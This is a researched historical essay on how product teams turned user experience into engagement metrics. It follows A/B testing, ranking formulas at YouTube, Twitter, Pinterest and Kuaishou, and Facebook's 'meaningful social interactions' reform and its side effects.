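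To turn a category into a number, a team first agreed on its goals, then on signals in people's behavior or attitudes that would show success or failure, and then on metrics to track. For the travel site from the beginning of this history, the goal could be that customers book the trip they want. Abandoning a booking halfway would be one signal of failure, and the metric would be the percentage of bookings that customers abandon. Rodden and colleagues wanted signals that change only when the user's experience gets better or worse. Total visits to the travel site don't meet that requirement, because they rose when its designers hid the confirmation code.

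HEART kept the older standard in its measures of happiness and task success, but it also treated engagement, adoption and retention as user-centered measures. Those three were the easiest to collect. Measuring happiness required a survey, and task success was hard to infer from server logs because the team often couldn't tell what a visitor had been trying to do. The framework didn't rank the five measures, so if Gmail users visited more often but took longer to finish their email, the team would have to decide for itself whether the product had improved.

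### Growth as a team's job

Startups adopted a simpler list. In 2007 McClure, who taught the Facebook class with Fogg that fall, began promoting five "startup metrics for pirates": acquisition, activation, retention, referral and revenue, whose initials spell AARRR. The metrics form a funnel. Out of 1,000 people who reach a site, perhaps 200 sign up and have a good first experience, 80 return, 20 invite a friend and 10 pay. The team finds the step where it loses the most people and runs experiments there. This is a sensible way for a small company to find out why it isn't growing. It also treats every step as progress toward revenue, and a person who gets what she needs in one visit and never returns counts as a loss.

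Larger companies gave the same work to growth teams, made up of engineers, analysts and marketers who ran experiments on sign-up pages, invitations and notifications. Facebook had such a team by 2008. These teams needed a target that nobody could raise with a few extra clicks, so daily active users (the number of different people who use a product on a given day) suited them better than page views. Kohavi and colleagues noted in 2012 that some companies had begun to use daily active users as a criterion for experiments.

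A target such as daily active users has some merit because people choose to open an app. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines retention measures, including daily active users, by that active choice to use the platform. But a designer can prompt the choice, and the day's count rises by one whether a woman opens the app to clear a notification or to answer her sister.

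The number of daily active users also changes slowly. Experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues estimated that a change in how social media posts are ranked takes around a month to produce half of its eventual effect on that number. If the effect builds up at a steady proportional rate, a two-week test captures little more than a quarter of it. Cunningham and colleagues say platforms deal with this by setting goals at several levels. The company aims for daily active users and revenue. Teams have goals over 6 to 12 months, which the company checks by comparing ordinary users with a group that did not get the new features. Teams test individual launches for a week or two, using quick measures such as clicks and the number of posts shown. An engineer could therefore spend most of her time raising measures that stand in for her team's goals, which themselves stand in for the company's.

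The word "engagement" made it easier to overlook these gaps. *What is User Engagement?* (Jansen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 241 research articles from 1993 to 2023, 181 of which defined the term. A language program scored each pair of definitions from 0 to 1 for similarity of meaning, and 95.8 percent of the pairs scored below 0.5. Among articles on social media alone, the figure was about 80 percent. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, and two short definitions can agree in substance while sharing few words.

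About half of the articles in the review measured engagement with logged activity and about a third with people's own reports. Only 34 articles combined different types of measure. Many definitions of engagement describe a good experience, and one common wording refers to the positive aspects of the interaction. But as Jansen and colleagues note, someone may click a lot because she is enjoying herself or because she can't find anything. A company that defines engagement as a good experience but measures it by clicks can report more clicking as a better experience.

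### What a lab study could still stop

Rodden and colleagues wrote that teams should compare metrics with findings from usability and field studies, and that metrics are no substitute for research early in a design. GV's *How to choose the right UX metrics for your product*, by a quantitative researcher at Google, likewise calls large-scale data analysis "just another UX research method" (UX means user experience).

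Teams used interviews and lab studies to help decide what to build, but the experiment had more influence because it came last, when they decided whether to launch. Kohavi and colleagues wrote that the evaluation criterion "drives the go/no-go decisions". A researcher who had watched five people struggle with a new menu could explain why they struggled, which an A/B test can't do. But to stop the launch, she would usually have needed to show the harm in a measure included in the criterion.

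Bing's most profitable test shows how such a measure worked as a check on revenue. In a later book with the same title as the 2012 paper, Kohavi recalled a new layout for the titles of ads. Within hours it set off an automatic alarm for suspiciously high revenue, which usually meant a bug. But the 12 percent gain was real, and worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing could accept the change because key user-experience measures did not get significantly worse. *Introduction and Motivation*, the book's opening chapter, explains that revenue alone would be a poor criterion, since a company could raise it by covering the site with ads. Bing therefore weighed revenue against sessions per user and several other measures.

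This gave users some protection, but harm to users was harder to detect than a gain in revenue. The revenue gain appeared in a few hours. When Song and colleagues deliberately damaged search results for seven weeks, people searched on only about 0.3 percent fewer days, and detecting that difference took an experiment with 2.2 million users. A launch that does not "significantly" hurt users may be harmless, or the harm may be too small or too slow for the test to detect.

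Surveys had the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues quote a 2020 Facebook document that calls measures of user sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Even large changes to the product usually had no statistically significant effect on whether users thought Facebook cared about them. Users' complaints can also make a problem look bigger than it is. When Google redesigned iGoogle, satisfaction fell at first and later recovered. The team concluded that users had mainly disliked having the page changed, and it kept the new design. A lab study in the first week could easily have led the team to the wrong decision.

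Companies seldom publish disputes of this kind, so it is hard to say how often a researcher's objection stopped a launch that the test results supported. The experts at the 2026 workshop agreed that experiments are one of several inputs to launch decisions, which also require judgment about costs and benefits outside the metrics. Each company decides how much weight to give that judgment, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it weighed testers' doubts about a ChatGPT update against favorable A/B tests.

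### When companies tested for longer

Google's search ads group found a case in which focusing on long-term effects benefited both users and the company. The group wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. Running a test for longer doesn't answer this, because people who are shown more ads have more to click on. This direct effect varies with the season and with other changes to the site, often by more than the learned effect the researchers wanted to measure.

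In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) separated the immediate effect of different ads from what users learned over months of seeing them. Once the test was over, they showed the experimental and control groups the same ads, so any remaining difference had to come from learning. To avoid waiting until the end, they also showed the experimental version to a fresh group of ordinary users each day, for that day only, and compared them with people who had been seeing it all along. Both groups saw the same ads that day, but only the second had grown used to them.

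In ten such studies, people's willingness to click on ads moved gradually toward a new level, higher or lower depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the group's conference paper, attributes the change to the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they linked to. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for these effects. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues reported was good for users and for the business. The new criterion still served Google's advertising income, and it protected users because annoying them would eventually reduce clicks on its ads.

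Facebook later got a similar result with notifications. Sigerson and colleagues report that the company ran an experiment for more than a year in which some users received only the notifications that seemed relevant to them. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, and a team that judged the change by time spent in the first weeks would have dropped it. After a year, however, these users were spending more time on Facebook than the comparison group.

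Even so, the choice of measure remained a problem. Meta (2022) described a program that sent Instagram's daily digest to the people most likely to click on it. The click rate rose significantly, but many of the messages went to active users who would have seen the same posts anyway. Meta saw this as an opportunity to send them fewer. In *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025), Meta reported a large drop in daily notifications and a higher click rate. Users probably welcome fewer interruptions, but the higher click rate adds little evidence that the change helped them, because dropping the notifications that people ignore raises the rate automatically.

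Longer tests can also favor features that annoy users. Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing images, spent more than a year testing badges, the small markers on an app's icon that indicate something new. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the badges raised daily active users by 7 percent at first and by 2.5 percent later on, so the long test still supported the badges after almost two-thirds of their apparent benefit had disappeared.

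Most of the experts at the workshop did not think short tests often point in the wrong direction. When Netflix reviewed 200 of its tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 percent of them. The exceptions mostly involved content quality, pricing, and games that pressure players to spend money. The experts also admitted that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because companies tend to stop very bad tests early, before anyone can see the long-term effect. Comparisons of short-term and long-term results mostly check a company's measure against the same measure later, so they can't show whether the measure reflects what users want.

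Goodhart's law applies to early measures too. One participant gave the example of a company that finds people active after 7 days tend to be active after 60 days. If it then sends everyone a notification every seven days, the early figure goes up but no longer predicts who will stay.

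## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement, 2012 to 2026

A company can use an A/B test to choose which of six designs to show every visitor, but it can't choose which of several hundred videos to show one person this way, because it can't run a separate experiment for every pairing of viewer and video. Social media and video companies instead used ranking models, which order posts or videos by predicting how each user will respond to them. The companies kept running experiments, but many of the experiments now compared one ranking model with another.

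Early research on recommendations was closer to user-centered design. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) traces much of it to researchers in human-computer interaction and information retrieval, who studied whether people trusted the suggestions, found them useful and were satisfied overall. The emphasis changed with the Netflix Prize, a contest launched in 2006 to predict the star ratings customers would give films. A rating at least records an opinion, but few people bother to rate things, so companies that needed training data in bulk turned to clicks and viewing times.

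### The ranking formula

A large video site chooses what to show in several stages, which Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Learned Ranking Function*. It first narrows its whole collection to a short list of candidates. A model then predicts how the user would respond to each one, a formula combines the predictions into a single score, and the site sorts the candidates by score. A last stage adjusts the list, for example to add variety. The formula is often a weighted sum:

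score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action, such as liking or commenting on the post. Each *w* is the weight the company gives that action. Wu and colleagues offer the weighted sum as an example of the hand-built formulas used at companies such as Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video app Kuaishou.

Suppose a feed has three posts to put in order for one reader, and a like always has a weight of 1.

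| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment has weight 1 | Score if a comment has weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| A local news story | 12% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| An angry post about a school closure | 5% | 4% | 0.09 | 0.45 |

With the lower comment weight, the photo ranks first and the angry post last. The higher weight reverses the order, as does any comment weight above 8. The reader's tastes and the model's predictions are the same in both cases.

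Engineers can check the probabilities against what people later do, but they can't check the weights this way, because a log of likes and comments doesn't record how much a comment is worth to the person who writes it. Somebody has to choose the weights, or the target toward which a search program tunes them. In 2018, Facebook chose to give more weight to comments and other exchanges between people.

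### Twitter's published weights

Companies rarely publish their weights, but in 2023 Twitter released much of its recommendation code and the weights its main feed was using on April 5.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like the post | 0.5 |
| Repost it | 1 |
| Reply to it | 13.5 |
| Reply, with the author then engaging with the reply | 75 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to a post there | 12 |
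| Open the conversation and like or reply to a post in it | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay for at least two minutes | 10 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Ask to see less of this, or block or mute the author | −74 |
| Report the post | −369 |

With Twitter's weights for likes and replies, the photo would score 0.24, the news story 0.33 and the angry post 0.57. But if the reader had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the angry post, its score would fall by 0.37, putting it last.

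Twitter gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like partly because people reply far less often. According to Twitter's notes on the code, its engineers first set the weights so that each action would contribute about equally to the average score, then adjusted them from time to time to improve the platform's metrics. The final weights therefore reflect both how rare an action is and what the company wanted more of, so the ratio doesn't show how much more Twitter valued a reply than a like.

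The 2023 values are now only of historical interest. In January 2026 the company, by then called X, published the code for a new feed ranked by a model derived from Grok, its AI system. The new feed still adds up weighted probabilities and still gives blocks, mutes and reports negative weights, but the release omits the weights' values.

### YouTube's change from views to watch time

A decade earlier, YouTube had faced the more basic question of which response to predict. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of its search and recommendations in early 2011, the team put the number of views above everything else, as he recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. A view began with a click, so uploaders had an incentive to use misleading titles and thumbnails. In a 2021 post for YouTube's blog, Goodrow gave the example of someone looking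 for highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match, then tries another video and finds another fan talking. Each of these clicks counts as a view, much as bad results at Bing led to more searches.

In March 2012 YouTube announced that it would start choosing related and recommended videos mainly by time watched. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old system to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it while changing channels. Views fell by about 20 percent in a day, and Goodrow told Business Insider that "everyone was about to go into therapy". The company kept the change. Viewing time rose immediately and continued to rise as the team made further adjustments.

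Ranking by watch time was an improvement for the tennis fan because it separated the video she wanted from the ones she abandoned, much as Microsoft's success rate did for search results. But Microsoft's measure stopped at 30 seconds, so a visit of an hour counted the same as a visit of a minute, while YouTube's measure kept increasing the longer someone watched.

The company also wanted more viewing for its own sake. In September 2012 YouTube told its creators that people watched over 4 billion hours a month, but that the site had "a lot of growing to do" because the average household watched several hours of television a day. That year its managers set a goal of a billion hours a day by the end of 2016, more than seven times the 2012 level of about 130 million. YouTube reached the goal in the fall of 2016.

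The new measure rewarded long visits as well as good videos. YouTube said it favored videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on later videos. Suppose a man watches a two-minute video on fixing a dripping tap, then closes the page and fixes it. If he had started with a less clear video, he might have watched two more. By the standard of the 1980s the clear video is better, but the less clear one produces more watch time. YouTube argued that people who watch more are happier with what they have found. That is often true, but Goodrow wrote in 2021 that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

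YouTube also told creators that making videos longer would not necessarily help, since viewers may give up on a sketch that drags on. Yet a 20-minute video that most people leave after five minutes collects more watch time than a three-minute video that everyone finishes. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022), a paper on Kuaishou's system, treats this as a common fault. A model trained on watch time learns to favor long videos more than people's interest in them justifies. People then watch those videos more, and the next model is trained on the resulting data.

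Kuaishou's engineers corrected for this by comparing each video with others of similar length. In a 24-hour test with about 15 million people in each group, the correction raised total watch time by 0.75 percent compared with a model that predicted watch time directly. A typical improvement at Kuaishou was about 0.1 percent. So the bias toward long videos had been reducing watch time as well as leading Kuaishou to show people videos they cared less about. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly.

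### How a click model can predict watch time

A system that ranks videos by watch time has to estimate it before the viewer clicks. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how YouTube did this with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. YouTube's one change was to weight each clicked example by the number of seconds watched, while examples without a click kept a weight of 1.

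To see why this works, suppose YouTube shows a video *N* times to similar viewers, who click on it *k* times. The first click leads to *T*₁ seconds of viewing, the second to *T*₂, and so on, for a total of *S* seconds.

1. Without weights, the model learns the odds of a click, which are the number of clicks divided by the number of times people did not click: *k* / (*N* − *k*).
2. With the weights, a click followed by 300 seconds of viewing counts as 300 clicks. The clicks therefore add up to *S* instead of *k*, and the learned odds become *S* / (*N* − *k*).
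3. The number YouTube wants is the average watch time each time it shows the video, counting zero when nobody clicks. That is *S* / *N*.
4. The learned odds equal this average divided by (1 − *k*/*N*). If people click only rarely, *k*/*N* is close to zero, and the odds are almost the same as the average watch time.

For example, if YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 20 people click and watch for an average of 300 seconds, the total watch time is 6,000 seconds, or 6 seconds per showing. The learned odds are 6,000 divided by the 980 showings without a click, or 6.12, which is only 2 percent too high. Logistic regression produces the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube applies the exponential function to get an estimate in seconds.

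The estimate combines how often people click on a video with how long they watch it. A video that one viewer in ten clicks on and watches for a minute has the same estimate, 6 seconds per impression, as a video that one in a hundred clicks on and watches for ten minutes. Covington and colleagues preferred this to ranking by click rate, which often promotes deceptive videos that people do not finish. They also wrote that YouTube kept adjusting the final ranking objective based on live A/B tests.

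The shortcut fails on apps that play full-screen videos automatically, because users don't click to start them. *Deconfounding Duration Bias* describes how Kuaishou's engineers instead counted a video as a success if its watch time was in roughly the top 40 percent. With that many successes, the learned odds are about two-thirds too high, so the engineers had to multiply them by a correction factor. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) predicts the range of likely watch times for each video rather than a single average, because a video that everyone watches for ten seconds can have the same average as one that most people skip and a few watch to the end.

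### Asking viewers whether it was worth it

Predicting watch time more accurately did not help viewers who regretted the time they spent watching, so YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars after watching it. It counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give the video four or five stars. Most viewers never see or answer a survey, so YouTube trained another model to predict how they would have responded. It checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

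*Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, by Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), describes how such predictions entered the ranking. Their model predicts both engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. The system multiplies the weighted predictions together instead of adding them, and the team adjusted the weights by hand to do well on both. The team was trying to correct what the paper calls a misalignment between people's logged behavior and the real value of a video to them.

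In a live test, the best version of the new model raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45 percent and survey satisfaction by 3.07 percent, compared with a simpler network. This shows that the two can improve together. But because the test compared two network designs, it doesn't show how much viewers gained from ranking videos partly by satisfaction. The team also had to rely mostly on logged behavior, since explicit feedback was too expensive to collect in large enough amounts.

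Another defect of logged behavior is that people tend to click whatever is at the top of a list. A model trained on those clicks learns to put the same videos at the top again. Zhao and colleagues added a small side network that estimated the effect of position during training, and left position out when ranking videos for real viewers. Engagement rose by 0.24 percent.

YouTube kept changing its metrics. Fortune (2019) reported that it had introduced two internal ones in the previous two years. One measured all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other, "quality watch time", was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people on their phones, but the company had not yet decided how the new approach would work.

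By 2024 YouTube had replaced its hand-built formula with one that a model learned. Wu and colleagues explain that the system estimates how much satisfaction will follow, over time, if a viewer clicks on a particular video. It then subtracts the satisfaction expected if the viewer leaves the page without clicking, since they might find something better through search or on the home page. When the engineers removed the subtraction as a test, the page's own recommendations appeared to improve by 0.2 percent, but the measure for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46 percent. A team responsible only for that page could easily have chosen the worse version. The tests lasted roughly a week, which is short for a system meant to improve long-term satisfaction.

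### Why time is worth money

Most of these companies make their money from advertising, which brought in about 98 percent of Meta's revenue in 2024. A feed shows an ad after every few posts, and advertisers pay for each showing or for each click or purchase that follows, so the company earns more when people scroll further. Suppose a woman sees 100 posts a day with an ad after every fifth post, and advertisers pay $8 per thousand ads shown. She sees 20 ads and brings in 16 cents. If a better ranking model gets her to see 110 posts, she sees 22 ads and brings in 17.6 cents. If she also opens the app on a day she would otherwise have skipped, the company earns another full day's revenue from her.

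Companies have been fairly open about the link between viewing time and revenue. In a 2012 post, YouTube promised creators that more watch time would bring them more revenue. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) describes work at the free streaming service Tubi that aims to maximize revenue through viewing time, and it calls both core business objectives.

Time also matters because companies compete for it. According to the Kuaishou paper, a person can like and share videos on several platforms, but the time she spends watching one is unavailable to the others. The paper says platforms therefore usually try to raise watch time and treat likes, follows and comments as limits, checking them to make sure that raising watch time hasn't done damage elsewhere.

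Ad revenue depends on more than how much time people spend. Ad prices vary with who is watching and whether they buy anything, and a tenth ad may be worth less than the first. Some content holds people's attention but puts off advertisers. Goodrow wrote that many advertisers refuse to appear beside videos that come close to breaking YouTube's rules, so each view of such a video is a lost chance to earn money. Advertising therefore gives a company a reason to want more time and more visits, but not in every case.

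### What platforms aimed for in 2026

By 2026 some platforms described their goal as long-term value to the user. YouTube judges this by whether people return and feel that they got value from the platform, according to PPC Land's account of remarks by Beaupré, a director at YouTube. He said that no single metric is a good indicator of value, that not all time spent is valuable, and that the weight of each signal varies from person to person.

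Pinterest has explained in detail how it turns such a goal into a score. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner et al., 2026) starts from the ideal of choosing each image, or "pin", for its effect on whether the user comes back. This is hard to do directly because people return days later or not at all, for many reasons, and the company can't tell which of the hundreds of pins they saw made the difference.

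So the team looked for early signs among people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 percent of them went on to use Pinterest on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. After adjusting for how many pins each person had seen, the team found that saving pins and following one pin to another were good signs, while clicking a lot and glancing at many topics were bad ones. The predictions were modestly accurate, scoring between 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

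People who visited for more than five minutes came back about 2.2 hours sooner, at the median, than people whose visits were shorter. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only an association. Enthusiasts will both stay longer and return sooner, so lengthening other people's visits may not bring them back any faster.

The team then added the early signs to its ranking formula, the same weighted sum as in the three-post example. A separate program searches for weights, and the team chooses ones that improve return rates without reducing immediate engagement. In an A/B test, rewarding pins that led to downloads and screenshots later in the visit raised "successful sessions" by 0.36 percent, total time by 0.10 percent and the number of weekly users by about 0.1 percent. The bar for a successful session is low, because the person only has to do one thing from a list that includes saving,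 searching and opening a pin.

Pinterest also began to penalize pins that people open and leave at once. The first version treated any visit under one second as a bad sign for all users. Overall figures for the home feed improved, but in a longer test, less frequent users came back less often. The team cut the threshold for those users to half a second, and the decline disappeared. In a month-long test of the new version, total time rose by 0.35 percent and people hid and reported fewer pins.

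This is a better target than clicks. Many people plausibly come to Pinterest to save ideas, and the company accepted slower, more difficult measurement to find out which behavior lasts. But Wang and colleagues measure what they call "long-term user value" through return visits and activity. Unlike YouTube's valued watchtime, their rewards do not include users' answers about whether the time was worthwhile.

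Meta has begun to automate some of the engineers' work. In *CORAL*, Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to adjust a live video recommender. The model decided how many candidates each of the system's sources could contribute to the short list, but it did not choose videos or set the weights on likes and comments. Every three days, it received figures on how well each source turned candidates into engaged views, along with its earlier decisions and their measured effects. It then proposed a new share for each source, a separate program kept the shares within a fixed computing budget, and the system applied them while a person supervised.

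The first proposal slightly increased watch time. The second went too far and had no significant effect. After several more cycles, viewing sessions rose by 0.16 percent and watch time by 0.15 percent in a test on millions of people, at no extra serving cost. A version that set different shares for different groups raised sessions among new users with little history by 0.23 percent. On another service, the same method saved millions of dollars a year in computing without measurably reducing engagement. Azhar and colleagues estimate that the language model cost tens of dollars per deployment and did in a few days what takes an engineer several weeks.

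The gains are small, and human engineers often match them. The greater change is that a company can pursue whatever target it sets more quickly and cheaply. CORAL's memory covers three cycles, or nine days, but Sigerson and colleagues reported an estimate that a ranking change takes well over a month to have its full effect on daily active users. CORAL will therefore probably learn mostly from fast responses and fail to detect a source of videos that people enjoy this week but tire of by next month. Meta's engineers plan to replace more of the human supervision with automatic limits. The method would work with any objective an operator can measure, but in the paper's sample prompt, the model's task is to judge how efficiently each part of the system "converts operating budget into engagement".

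## Attempts to correct the platforms, 2013 to 2026

While engineers were learning to predict people's responses more accurately, some of their colleagues argued that the companies were pursuing the wrong goal. Tristan Harris, the former student of Fogg's who later worked at Google, made this case in a 2013 internal slide presentation called *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention*. In STVP's *Questioning What You Do* (2024), a talk at Stanford, he recalled sending it to about ten people. The next morning 150 colleagues had it open at once, and later that day 450 did. People brought it up with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, in three meetings.

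Harris wanted Google to ask what it would mean for email to benefit people's lives. Someone who checks her email 20 times a day counts as an engaged user under Google's HEART framework, and she may finish every task without an error. She might still prefer to check it twice a day, and neither a usability test nor a usage log would reveal that.

### Time Well Spent

Harris named his campaign Time Well Spent. In a 2015 talk, which Data & Society's *An Ethical Attention Economy* announced, he proposed a certification for technology similar to the organic label on food. Companies would try to maximize a rating of time well spent instead of time spent. This required a way to measure whether people had spent their time well, and no such label came into common use.

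The campaign had more success with phone settings. Voices of VR's *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris* says that Harris left Google after feeling he could change little from inside. It credits the movement with many of the features that Apple and Google later added to help people use their phones more mindfully. Google introduced its digital wellbeing dashboard with Android 9 in August 2018. *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)* describes that version of Android as the culmination of five years of thinking that began with the slides. The link is plausible, but other causes, including bad publicity, could also have contributed during those five years.

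A dashboard shows a user that he spent two hours on a video app and lets him set a daily limit, but it doesn't change how the app chooses videos. If he sets the limit at 30 minutes, the app still ranks the videos he sees in that time the same way.

### Williams on attention and freedom

James Williams, who had worked at Google for over ten years and knew Harris through the campaign, gave it a philosophical basis. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy* (2017), he asks the reader to imagine a new GPS device that works on the first trip, takes the driver a few blocks from her destination on the second, and leaves her miles away on the third. Williams argued that anyone would return such a device, yet people put up with the same failure every day from the technologies that direct their attention.

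Williams starts from the economist Herbert Simon's observation in the 1970s that attention becomes scarce when information is abundant. Companies then compete for attention, and the designs that capture the most of it win, increasingly by exploiting psychological biases. In the short term, these designs keep people from doing what they meant to do. Over a longer period, people may fail to live as they want to, or lose some of their capacity to reflect and control themselves. This last harm makes it harder for people to "want what we want to want", a phrase Williams took from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

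The GPS comparison is imperfect because a driver enters an address, but most people who open a feed have not told it where they want to go, so nobody can measure how far off course it has taken them. A defender of the companies could add that drivers abandon a faulty GPS, while people return to their feeds by choice. Williams could reply that returning proves little if the product has weakened users' judgment. That may be true of some users, but logs can't show which ones, because people would come back under either explanation. Williams therefore needed different evidence, and he said so in general terms when he urged people to make sure "we measure everything we value".

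### Dark patterns

Other critics focused on cases where the user's goal is clear. In 2010 Harry Brignull, a British user experience designer, started a website cataloging what he called dark patterns, interfaces that steer users against their interests. One is the "roach motel", a subscription that takes a click to start and a phone call to cancel. Another is "confirmshaming", where the button for declining an offer has a humiliating label such as "No thanks, I hate saving money".

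The catalog gave designers and regulators names for particular tricks, and a usability test can expose most of them. If 20 people set out to cancel a subscription and 12 give up, the design has failed by the usability standards of the 1980s. An endless feed is harder to classify because it may not deceive anyone.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made the most ambitious attempt by a company to correct what it optimized for. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, adopted Harris's phrase, saying he wanted time on Facebook to be "time well spent". He changed the goal he gave product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Research suggested that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice,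 predicting that time spent and "some measures of engagement will go down".

In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook said that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had cut time on the platform by roughly 50 million hours a day, an average of about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. But it had made those changes before Zuckerberg's announcement, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the new ranking.

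Most of what outsiders know about the new ranking comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), used them to identify a second motive for the change, which was Facebook's fear that people might eventually stop using the site. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. In an internal training video, an employee cited an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, then gave the business reason that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

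The two motives were compatible and led to the same formula. Facebook assigned points to each interaction and arranged the News Feed to maximize the total. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

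Here is how two invented posts would score before the multipliers.

| Interaction | Points each | Photo of a newborn baby | Attack on a political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 likes, 100 points | 20 likes, 20 points |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 20 hearts, 100 points | 60 angry faces, 300 points |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 comments, 150 points | 25 comments, 750 points |
| Total | | 350 points | 1,070 points |

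The photo gets more responses than the attack, 125 against 105, but the attack scores three times as many points. A high enough multiplier for friends could put the photo ahead. A comment earns the same base points whether it congratulates or insults.

According to KEYT, a television station in California, Facebook consulted users about these values by surveying over 69,000 people in five countries on the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, so the company adjusted the weights it gave to different relationships. But the questions were about feedback, and a person can value her sister's comments without wanting to see more posts that strangers are arguing about.

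Facebook had given reactions extra weight before the reform. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported that the company had counted an emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. Nieman Lab (2021) quotes the company's reasoning that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so suggested that the post had made a greater emotional impression. An emoji may indicate a stronger feeling, but "angry" earned the same five points as "love", although Zuckerberg had acknowledged that people could use reactions to show dislike.

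### What Facebook's researchers reported

The reform worked by Facebook's own business measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, time spent fell as Facebook had predicted, comments declined more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day, which mattered more to the company than time spent, mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

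Publishers noticed a change too. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's videos and articles on self-care and animals, meanwhile, had trouble spreading. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a business reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own data scientists cited his complaint in a memo that warned of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

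Political parties adapted too. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative, and blamed the new ranking. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These were the parties' own accounts, and parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their negative campaigning. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on public pages about Spanish politics rose 43 percent over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier anyway.

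According to a Washington Post article excerpted in Machine Learning Times, a company employee warned early on that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Other researchers found the same kinds of content unusually common among reshares.

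Those findings are correlations, so they don't show how much misinformation people would have seen under a different formula. Facebook got better evidence by changing the formula. One part of it, "downstream MSI" (MSI was Facebook's abbreviation for meaningful social interactions), raised a post's rank if the model predicted that people would keep commenting on it and sharing it as it passed from user to user. In early tests, weakening this part's effect on the ranking of posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content.

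### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Hagey and Horwitz give most of the history of the proposed corrections. The value of reactions in 2020 comes from *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents.

| Date | Correction | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Limit "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster | A data scientist proposed it in a memo; researchers later focused on downstream MSI |
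| Spring 2020 | Reduce downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Adopted it |
| April 2020 | Extend a similar change to other kinds of post | Zuckerberg declined to apply it broadly |
| By September 2020 | Lower the value of emoji reactions from 5 points to between 0 and 2 | Adopted it |
| August 2021 | Give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts | Gradually expanded its tests |

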